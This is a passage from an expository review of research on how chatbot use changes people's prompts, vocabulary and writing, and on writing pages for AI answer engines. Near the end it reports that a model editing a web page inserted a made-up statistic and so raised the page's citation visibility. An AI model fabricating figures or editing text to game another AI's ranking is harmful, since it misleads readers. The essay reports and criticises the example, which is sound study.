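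WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) read only 30 pairs of earlier and later WildChat prompts, from April 2023 to May 2024. The later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. An early user asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one told the model to write prompts for the image program Midjourney and follow a set of guidelines. The Midjourney prompt looks like a copied template, and templates make prompts longer even if users haven't learned to write longer ones themselves. Hicke and Tomlinson found that English sentences in WildChat became slightly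 shorter.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English-language prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public with the share function. Two AI models labeled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. "Please", thanks and other politeness markers appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. Among indirect requests, those like "Can you translate this?" fell from 25% to 12%. Fragments such as "to English" and pasted text with no instruction rose from 24% to 40%.

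The largest change was in how often users named the action they wanted. Among requests for a task, the share that did so fell by 14.9 points, from 62.9% to 48.0%. Longer conversations could explain some of this, since a follow-up like "try again" names no action, and follow-ups rose from 55% to 63% of the task requests. But if their share had stayed at 55%, the 2025 figure would have been

0.448 × 55.4% + 0.552 × 43.6% ≈ 48.9%

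where 55.4% and 43.6% are the 2025 rates for opening prompts and follow-ups. Longer conversations therefore account for only about one of the 14.9 points.

Šekrst and Karlić think users now trust the model to work out what they mean. That is plausible, but they also warn that ChatGPT's users in 2025 were a larger and different group, and that people may share conversations because they are unusually successful or funny. They found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people trade prompting tips.

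Anthropic (2026), in its report *Learning curves*, found that prompts on its chatbot site Claude.ai had become slightly simpler within three months.

| Chatbot | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | April to September 2024 | Sentence length | Up about 50% |
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | Reading of 30 pairs of prompts | Longer, more structured |
| ChatGPT, shared conversations | 2023 and 2025 | Task requests that name the action | 62.9% to 48.0% |
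| Claude.ai | November 2025 and February 2026 | Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 to 11.9 years |

All four results can be true because they measure different things. If a user pastes in a contract and types nothing else, the contract's long sentences would make the prompt complex by the Copilot measure. But the prompt also adds to the trend toward terse, less polite requests, because it names no task and contains no "please".

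The users and dates differ too. Copilot's users came to it through a search engine, and a prompt that is only a website's name counts as a very short sentence. As people used Copilot less for looking things up and more for writing, sentences would have become longer even if nobody changed how they wrote for a given task. The ChatGPT comparison runs to 2025, when models could interpret short fragments better than they could in 2023.

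### Following the same users

Any of these trends could come from changes in who uses chatbots rather than changes in how each person uses them. To check for this at Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users through about 813,000 conversations. They treated people as new if they had not used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, and deliberately included many heavy users, who are rare. They then split each user's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

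Individual users' sentences became only 6–10% longer. The share of conversations in which users completed their task rose by 0–2%, and the range of tasks and topics each user brought narrowed by roughly 10–30%. Over the same period, changes in the population were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. The heavy users wrote complex prompts from their earliest conversations.

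Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that new users with different habits drove most of the population trend. But their sample may exaggerate that trend. Because it leaves out everyone who used Copilot before April, it began with only newcomers, many of whom would soon stop. By September it also included people who had kept using Copilot, and who had written longer sentences from the start. The average would therefore have risen even if each month's newcomers had been alike. But the newcomers did differ. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, a group that excludes long-term users, those who joined later wrote more complex messages.

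Six months is also a short time, and an average over many individuals can hide people who changed in opposite directions.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) looked more closely at wording. They separated the request from the phrasing around it in the opening prompts of 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is the phrasing and the rest is the request. They used a language model to turn each part into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and counted a phrasing as new if its numbers were far enough from those of everything the user had written before.

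Among regular users, the average number of different phrasings after i sessions was close to

1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

and the average number of different requests was close to

0.645 × i + 0.898

After 5 sessions, that comes to about 2 phrasings and 4 kinds of request, and after 20 sessions, 3.5 phrasings and 14 kinds. People kept finding new uses for the chatbot but asked for them in much the same way. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled each user's sessions into a random order, the phrasings no longer grew more alike, so the pattern reflects a change over time. Different users did not converge on a common style, which they might have done if practice led everyone to the same best way of prompting.

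Early wording also predicted later wording. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later prompts, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that the first sessions shape later habits, and they fitted a regression meant to allow for differences between people. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is itself a fixed difference between people, so the regression can't distinguish users who picked up the habit in their first five sessions from users who were already polite before they used a chatbot.

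In October 2023 WildChat added GPT-4, a more capable model than its existing GPT-3.5, and 246 GPT-3.5 users went on to try it. Their first few GPT-4 prompts differed more in phrasing from their last few GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users experimenting again with phrasing. The users may instead have switched once from one settled phrasing to another, since the study did not compare the GPT-4 prompts with each other. They also chose to try GPT-4, perhaps for new kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference because people phrase some tasks differently from others, with requests for emotional support standing out most.

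WildChat identifies users only by their IP addresses. One address can cover a whole office, and one person can appear under several. Prompts from several people sharing an address would vary more, making habits look weaker than they are. Automated use makes habits look stronger, since a script that sends the same template hundreds of times looks like a user with very fixed habits. Hicke and Tomlinson found a lot of such traffic in WildChat, though the heaviest came after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied.

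WildChat also has too many heavy users to represent the public. Even among people who used it on ten days or fewer, 22% of conversations were about creative writing and 15% about programming, compared with about 4% and 5% among Copilot's light users. However, the Copilot study, which identified people by logins and cookies, also found evidence of stable habits.

### What longtime users do better

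Anthropic's data are the best recent evidence that people learn to prompt. In a sample from February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. Longtime users also wrote more sophisticated prompts, and the schooling needed to understand a prompt rose by almost a year for every year since the user had signed up. They were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several steps and less likely to hand the whole task over.

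Anthropic says this is consistent with learning by doing, but a gap of that size needs no learning. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 65%. If three-quarters of the less successful group quit within six months and everyone else stays, the average among those who remain is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%

although nobody has improved. Controlling for the task doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic acknowledges it, and also notes that early adopters may have been more technical to begin with. The Copilot results make both explanations more credible, because there the heavy users differed from the others from the start. Following the same Claude users from their first week would show how much they learn.

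The same report explains how prompts on Claude.ai could get simpler overall while experienced users wrote more sophisticated ones. An increase in sign-ups around February brought in more casual users, and some coding work moved to Anthropic's other products. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, with more questions about topics such as sports results and the weather.

### Rewriting prompts for a better model

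People can change their prompts within minutes when they see what each attempt produces. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it with an AI image generator. The most successful fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, and didn't tell them which system they had.

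People using DALL-E 3 without automatic prompt rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened over their ten attempts. The extra words were also descriptive, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both sets of prompts.

To find out whether the rewording helped, Jahani and colleagues later ran both sets of prompts through both models and scored how closely each image matched its target. The improvement from DALL-E 2 users to DALL-E 3 users then splits into two parts:

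- Old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on the new model than on the old one.
- New prompts scored 0.0079 higher than old prompts when both ran on the new model.

The total gain of 0.0164 was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. About half came from the better model and half from what people wrote, though the estimate for the users' half is less certain than the estimate for the model's half. The new prompts had no clear advantage on DALL-E 2, so people had learned what suited the model they were using.

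The automatic rewriting removed 58% of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the prompt's meaning, which is a serious fault when the goal is to copy a picture. Rewriting might do less harm, or even help, when a user has only a vague idea of what they want.

These participants had reasons to adapt that Copilot's users usually lack. They had a visible target, a new picture after every attempt, and a chance to earn a bonus. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter typically sees one letter and never finds out what a different prompt would have produced. Zhu and colleagues also looked only at the first prompt of each conversation. A user who rewords a request five times in one conversation, then starts the next with the usual phrasing, would look unchanged in their data.

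Jahani and colleagues' own theory offers a possible reason why better models might lead to longer prompts in one case and shorter prompts in another. They suppose that the quality of a result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill, and x is the effort put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs the user k, the best amount of effort is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

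They state that this effort rises as models improve, but it does so only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best effort is 3.5 when θ is 0.2 and 3.7 when θ is 0.25, but it drops to 2.3 when θ is 1. Extra detail becomes more worth writing as a weak model improves, until the model is good enough to need little of it. This could explain both the longer prompts for DALL-E 3 and the short ones people sent to ChatGPT in 2025, although neither study tested for a turning point.

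### Playing a word game with a model

People in conversation also adapt to each other, for example by picking up a partner's words. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) tested whether people adapt differently to a language model. Twenty people in the United Kingdom played a word game, sometimes with another person and sometimes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers sometimes mislabeled the partner. In each round, both partners wrote down a word at the same moment and then saw each other's word. They continued, without reusing earlier words, until they wrote the same one. In one game, a player who started with "sunshine" and a model that started with "cellar" both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

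Players reached a shared word about equally often with GPT-4o (72% of games) and with people (78%), but successful games took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with people. The label made no measurable difference, so players seem to have reacted to how their partner played rather than to what they believed it was. But the study had only twenty players, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the label.

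With GPT-4o, players also chose words that were less closely related to their partner's last word. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved toward the player's words more than a person would, and that players responded by letting it do so instead of moving toward its words. That would be a change in strategy, but GPT-4o may just have chosen words that people found hard to connect with anything, which would also slow the game down. In questionnaires after each game, players described their partner's strategy in similar terms whether it was a person or a model, which doesn't support the first explanation.

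*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a game where partners refer to abstract shapes. Pairs of one person and one model were less accurate and shared less of their wording than pairs of people or pairs of models, though their messages were as long as those of human pairs.

A theoretical paper published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026 goes much further, proposing that customers who often deal with humanlike service bots start to mirror them and make themselves easier for a machine to process. It calls this change "robotoid humanness". In the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, one of the researchers describes a loop in which the customer acts, the robot responds, and over time the customer internalizes the exchange. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Alarming Study Suggests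 That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* that nobody has yet tested the framework in the real world, although the university presents the change as something the research "found".

If the theory is right, different customers' requests should become more alike. WildChat's users formed habits, but those habits did not converge, which is weak evidence against the theory. However, ChatGPT accepts almost any wording, and a service bot that can handle only a few kinds of request may put more pressure on customers to use a standard form.

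### What drift does to a model trained on other prompts

Developers often train models on prompts that real users sent to earlier models. If the prompts or the users then change, the new model may be poorly prepared for the requests it gets. Seegmiller and Preum designed a test called LENS to measure how much this matters.

The researchers divided WildChat prompts into 12 periods, 8 groups of users and 9 places. Users were grouped by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. The researchers then fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one slice of the data and the answers OpenAI's models had given. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

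The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost. These are the averages over the three models:

| Mismatched model trained on | Lost | Won | Tied | Lost, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompts | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| Another user group's prompts | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Another place's prompts | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as an average loss of 73%. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, and a loss counts the same whether the answer was slightly worse or useless, so the figure doesn't mean the models became 73% worse. By this measure, training on earlier prompts was only a small disadvantage, though it tended to grow with the time between training and testing. The test probably understates the effect of time, because the matched model trained on all prompts up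 to and including the test period, so many of its training prompts were as old as the other model's.

The near-total losses across groups and places are harder to explain by differences in the prompts. Seegmiller and Preum used a score called MAUVE to measure how similar two sets of prompts were. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, prompts from different periods scored 0.54, and prompts from different user groups scored 0.61. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as models mismatched by period.

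Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data, but prompts from the same people could appear in both sets, and heavy users often sent slight variations of one template. A matched model's training data could therefore have included near-copies of its test prompts. Language may also have affected the comparison of places. The researchers meant to use only English prompts, but the example they print from Paris is in French.

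LENS also can't show why the prompts changed, including whether old users learned new habits or new users brought their own, though the cause makes little difference to a developer whose model has to answer them. The large losses also come from small models fine-tuned on a narrow set of prompts, such as 10,000 from a single user group. A company that tunes a small model on its current customers' prompts and then opens it to new customers could see similar losses. A general assistant trained on a much wider range of prompts would probably lose less.

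## How chatbots' wording entered human writing and speech, 2022 to 2026

People read chatbots' replies, and some of the wording has spread. The best-known example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the scientific publisher MDPI and found "delve" in 0.5% of those from 2021 and 4.9% of those from 2024.

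That tenfold increase could have happened without anyone changing their own vocabulary. Authors who have a model write a paragraph or polish a draft may publish "delve" without having chosen the word. Others may have picked it up and now use it unaided. Only the second group has changed its own language, but word counts don't distinguish the two groups.

Suppose a word appears in 2% of articles written without a model and 20% of articles that a model wrote or edited. If a quarter of authors start using a model, the overall share rises from 2% to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%. The word becomes about three times as common, even though people don't use it any more often when they write without a model.

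### Scientific papers and web pages

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large count of words in science, covering 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It tested 14,484 words for a change in trend after 2022 and found that 796 surged in use, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose and then fell.

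Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligibly small because the papers contain tens of millions of different words. But most of those words must be very rare, and the affected words make up about 7% of the words the researchers tested. With so many tests, some of the changes will be due to chance. Their stronger evidence for continuity is that the variety of words within a paper showed no break in 2022 in any of the five fields they studied.

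Punctuation has changed too. The share of clinical preprints on medRxiv with an em dash in their discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, reaching 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. But *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) warns that an em dash doesn't show that a machine wrote the text, since the dash may come from translation, editing or the writer's own habit.

Much of the new text on the wider web is written or edited with AI. For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages through an AI-text detector. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

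A page needed a score of only 0.2 to count, so the total includes pages that people wrote and a model then edited. Pew Research Center reports that the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. These errors have little effect on the overall figure, but they could account for much of the roughly 1% of pages flagged on .edu and .gov sites. The 35% figure is less certain than the 10%, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample.

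Bestvater and colleagues also counted four features that chatbots favor, on pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

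Pew reports that the AI-associated words more than doubled in frequency, but most of that increase came within 2023. The figure for early 2023 is probably based on few pages, since there had been little time to publish after ChatGPT's release. From late 2023 to early 2026, the words became only 21% more common.

AI-written pages could explain the whole rise in em dashes. If people still used 5.8 per 10,000 words, and models used 22 on the third of pages that they wrote or edited, the average would be

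(2/3) × 5.8 + (1/3) × 22 ≈ 11.2

which is the figure for early 2026. Pew's study is therefore good evidence that the web's language has changed, but it can't show that people's language has. Counting dashes only on pages that the detector judges human wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone who has thoroughly absorbed a chatbot's style may look like AI to the detector.

### Whether writing became more alike

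Chatbots could also make different people's writing more similar. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this in a study of more than 880,000 texts that Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026. For each month, they measured how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts, and fitted a model of roughly this form:

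variety = a + b × time + c × (1 after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + d × (time since the release)

Here b is the trend before the release, c is any sudden change at the release, and d is the change in trend afterward. A negative c means that variety dropped suddenly, and a negative d means that it then fell faster, or rose more slowly, than before the release.

Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), reports both a sharp drop and a sustained effect. The sustained effect appeared in all three collections the researchers followed over time: Reddit stories, computer science abstracts, and local news articles from Patch. But only the Patch articles showed a statistically significant sudden drop. The Reddit stories showed an estimated sudden rise, though it could easily be chance.

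The drop at Patch is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT. For ChatGPT to cause a sudden change at its release, many contributors would have had to start using it almost at once. Patch was the only collection where the amount of detected AI text did not significantly predict later changes in variety. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but the Reddit test used readings from the previous 20 months, which meant estimating dozens of coefficients from less than seven years of monthly data.

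The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT, and the trend sped up afterward. Bekkerman and colleagues found that variety held steady, but they measured the variety of words within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues compared papers with each other. The two findings are compatible because papers can each have a rich vocabulary and still resemble one another.

The researchers had three models rewrite texts from before ChatGPT to see what editing alone does. The rewritten texts were usually less varied. When GPT-3.5 rephrased Reddit stories, for example, the variance in complexity fell 31%, from 0.0091 to 0.0063. One model made the abstracts more varied when asked only to fix grammar, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

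Rewriting also weakened clues about the author. The researchers trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, gender, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. The classifiers' average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06. The score for age fell most, from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from random guessing. The classifiers also misclassified more Republicans as Democrats and more young writers as older ones.

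A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover some of these clues, since a model may change the signs of age or personality without erasing them. The loss came from a model editing finished texts, so it shows what readers lose when people send their writing through a chatbot. It doesn't show that people now write less personally by themselves.

An essay-writing trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) suggests that a model's effect on people's writing depends on how they use it. Essays by people who relied heavily on a model formed a cluster separate from the varied essays of people without one. People who only asked a model for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays closer to those written without one. Much of the growing similarity in writing may therefore come from text that models produce, with little change in how the people who consult them write.

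### "Delve" in conversation

People can't paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation, so speech is a better place than writing to look for words they have adopted. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and in July 2026 they revised the study to include many more podcasts.

They first needed a list of ChatGPT's favorite words. They asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or clarify texts written before ChatGPT, and compared the share of texts containing each word before and after. If that share is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and a word's score is

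GPT score = ln(odds in edited texts) − ln(odds in original texts)

A word that appears in 1% of the originals and 40% of the edited versions scores about 4.2. The main analysis used scores from scientific abstracts, where "delve" had the highest score, above 4. Words such as "boast", "meticulous" and "swift" also scored high.

The researchers then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept only those with at least two speakers taking turns. To remove scripted dialogue, they trained a classifier on human ratings of how spontaneous the speech sounded, based on signs such as filler words, hesitations and corrections. The classifier agreed with the human ratings for about 90% of new samples. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

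They transcribed everything with the same software, because a change of software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common in May 2020, probably because YouTube had started transcribing it.

The next problem was to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. The researchers used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for "delve" from other words. They looked for words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before the release, leaving out close synonyms and any that ChatGPT noticeably favors or avoids. They then chose weights so that the weighted average of these words tracked "delve" as closely as possible:

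expected use of "delve" = Σ weight × use of comparison word

Researchers estimated that 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison words implied, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. For example, if the comparison words implied that "delve" should appear in 2.5% of episodes, a 44% increase would put it in 3.6%.

To check whether such a gap could be chance, they repeated the procedure for each of 100 comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favored it. "Delve" departed from its stand-in more sharply than any of those words did from theirs, relative to how well each pair had matched before the release.

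Use of "delve" rose by 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business ones, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. It rose by only 9% in a general sample and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. This pattern would make sense if people who work with technology were exposed to chatbots' wording first. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a clear margin, and two clearly declined.

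Speech and writing sometimes moved in opposite directions. "Underscore" was one of the two words that clearly declined in the podcasts, yet the share of MDPI articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't decline in speech either, although several declined in papers. Most of the change in scientific writing therefore probably comes from text that models wrote or edited, and far less from changes in authors' own vocabulary.

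The synthetic control is valid only if ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee. The spontaneity classifier was applied only to the middle of each episode, but a single "delve" anywhere in the episode was enough to count, so a host who opened an unscripted interview by reading an introduction from ChatGPT could have added to the total. The analysis also compares all the episodes from each month without following individual speakers, so some of the rise could come from people who already liked such words starting podcasts after ChatGPT came out. Removing the channels that used "delve" most made little difference, but that doesn't rule out a more general change in who makes podcasts.

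Another difficulty with speech is that the formal words associated with AI may not come up. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of technology and science podcasts, found only 20 of the 34 such words it looked for.

### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking with a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. They had 496 people each play 12 rounds of a game. In each round, a chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant guessed which one, learned whether the guess was right, and then described the correct picture aloud.

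The chatbot consistently used one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup" and "fix" or "repair", and the set of words each participant saw was chosen at random. Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. In these descriptions, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

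Because the chatbot's words were chosen at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. It is less clear whether participants came to prefer those words in general. They were describing pictures for someone who would play the same game, so they may have kept the words that had worked in it. When the researchers later asked which word they preferred, with no game to play, participants still favored the chatbot's word, but by a smaller margin, picking it 63% of the time when chance would give 50%.

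The test also came only minutes after the game and used everyday words that people already knew, so it can't show how long the change lasts or whether a rare word like "delve" spreads in the same way. It does show that people can pick up a chatbot's wording without noticing, which makes the podcast result easier to believe. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to the effect human partners have on each other's words.

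### Why "delve" declined

"Delve" then became less common. Its share of MDPI articles fell from 4.9% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, and 30 of the 80 terms that Thelwall and Kousha tracked declined that year. The word's use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024. By early 2026, it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, think people dropped "delve" because it had become a known sign of AI. In abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT also favors "significant", but that word is too common to arouse suspicion, and its use kept rising. Other researchers had attributed the decline to OpenAI's new model GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it in May, after the decline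 began.

The timing doesn't settle the matter, because models had started to use "delve" less before GPT-4o was available, and an author could use the word much less just by switching models. Yakura and colleagues found that editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in an arXiv abstract by about 380, compared with 100 for GPT-4-turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 used the word less than people did. If "delve" appeared in one original abstract in 2,000, editing by GPT-3.5 would raise that to about 16% of abstracts, GPT-4-turbo to 5% and GPT-4o to 2%.

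The podcasts are better evidence of avoidance. If people had merely stopped picking up the word from chatbots, its use should have drifted back to the expected level. In the general sample it fell well below that level, which suggests that some speakers were avoiding it. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 7% to 57% below the expected level. That level also becomes less reliable as the years pass, because it comes from a stand-in built on data from before 2023.

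Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, found that such rises and falls are unusual. For each of nine overlapping three-year periods, they took the 100 words whose frequency in computer science abstracts had changed most. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period, while words for research topics showed a much smaller change. They don't claim to know the cause, since newer models may also use these words less.

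They also modeled the incentive to avoid detection, building on the strategic classification described earlier. A writer chooses how much of the work to give to a model and how much to revise the result, in order to maximize

quality − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of revising

The model predicts the rise and fall, but also that a detector can lead some people to use AI more. In an invented example, a writer's own draft is worth 10 points and a chatbot's draft is worth 9, because readers dislike its stock phrases. With no detector, the writer uses their own draft. Suppose a detector would flag either draft unless it is revised, and a flag lowers a draft's value by 5 points. Revising the writer's own draft raises its value to 11 but takes 3 points of effort, leaving 8. Revising the chatbot's draft raises its value to 13 but takes 4.5 points of effort, leaving 8.5. The writer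 now does best by revising the chatbot's draft, since an unrevised draft would be worth at most 5 after the flag.

### Editing oneself to avoid suspicion

Some people now change their wording to avoid sounding like AI, even in text they wrote without it. Will Barnett, who recruits for startups in California, says he rewrites his own messages because they sound like AI. "It's trained me to be more like it," he says in Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026). One writer told Axios that he avoids em dashes and now second-guesses himself (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports that many academics avoid words associated with AI.

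These accounts don't show how common the habit is. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their own style. They removed 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI, perhaps because dashes are better known as a sign of AI.

Pew's counts also show a possible sign that people are avoiding chatbots' wording. AI-associated words and "it's not just X, it's Y" became slightly less common in early 2026, although AI-written pages became more common. Bestvater told SFGATE, in remarks reposted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), that people trying to sound different from AI could cause this pattern. Newer models that use these phrases less could also cause it. Em dashes kept rising, so if people are avoiding them, AI-written text has more than offset the decrease.

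### Imitation, and the reply that media always change language

Very little of this looks like reinforcement. In the picture game, participants got feedback on whether they had understood the chatbot, but no reward for saying "mug". Most didn't notice that they were copying. This is norm learning in its simplest form. Reinforcement may still play a part if, for example, colleagues praise an email that sounds like ChatGPT, but none of these studies measured such rewards.

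People avoid chatbots' words more deliberately than they adopt them. A student who deletes "delve" for fear of a detector is adapting strategically, as are creators who write "unalive" to get past a filter. Someone who drops the word after seeing others mocked for it has learned from other people's experience, as Larson did when companies fired his friends over tweets.

Yakura and colleagues accept that language has always changed with its media, and they place chatbots in a line that runs from writing and the printing press to broadcasting and the internet. Events also change which words people use. In the podcasts the team studied, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and later declined. The researchers argue that "delve" is different because it doesn't name anything new, since people could already "explore" or "examine" a subject.

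This answers only part of the objection, because earlier media also spread fashionable words. A bigger difference is that a few companies' models talk individually with hundreds of millions of people in much the same voice. Yakura and colleagues point out that early broadcasting also reached many people from a few sources. But a broadcaster couldn't answer each listener or rewrite their emails. A company can also change the wording for all its users at once by releasing a new model. It is still unclear how much this affects speech, because the measured changes involve a small set of words, and "delve" lost its gains within about two years.

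## Writing for AI evaluators and AI search, 2023 to 2026

People mostly pick up a chatbot's wording without trying to. They have more reason to change their writing on purpose when a model selects web pages to cite or applicants to shortlist, much as political parties said they wrote harsher posts to suit Facebook's ranking. Such changes can improve the page or application, or they can only raise its score, like the unread books in the school example from strategic classification.

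### How an answer engine picks its sources

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, is a search service that replies with a written answer and links to its sources. It typically rewrites the user's question as several search queries, ranks the pages it finds, and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer and cites some of them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested a small ChatGPT model on 651 questions about home internet. For each question, the model wrote about four queries, consulted 26 pages and cited 3.

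Website owners have long edited their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to answer engines. In generative engine optimization, website owners edit a page so that it takes up more of the engine's answer.

They built a simple engine that gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. For each of about 1,000 questions, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model edit it in nine different ways. They measured the page's visibility by adding up the sentences that cited it:

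visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in answer

The exponential gives less weight to later sentences. In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 41% as much as the first. The researchers scaled the results so that the visibility of all cited pages adds up to 100.

| Edit | Visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
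| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, backfired. On Perplexity, a commercial engine, quotations raised visibility by about a fifth and statistics by 9%.

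Quotations and statistics help readers only if they are accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a sentence that had no figure, and the page's visibility for that question rose by 66%. If the figure is wrong, the edit made the page worse despite raising its visibility.

### Why later tests found smaller gains

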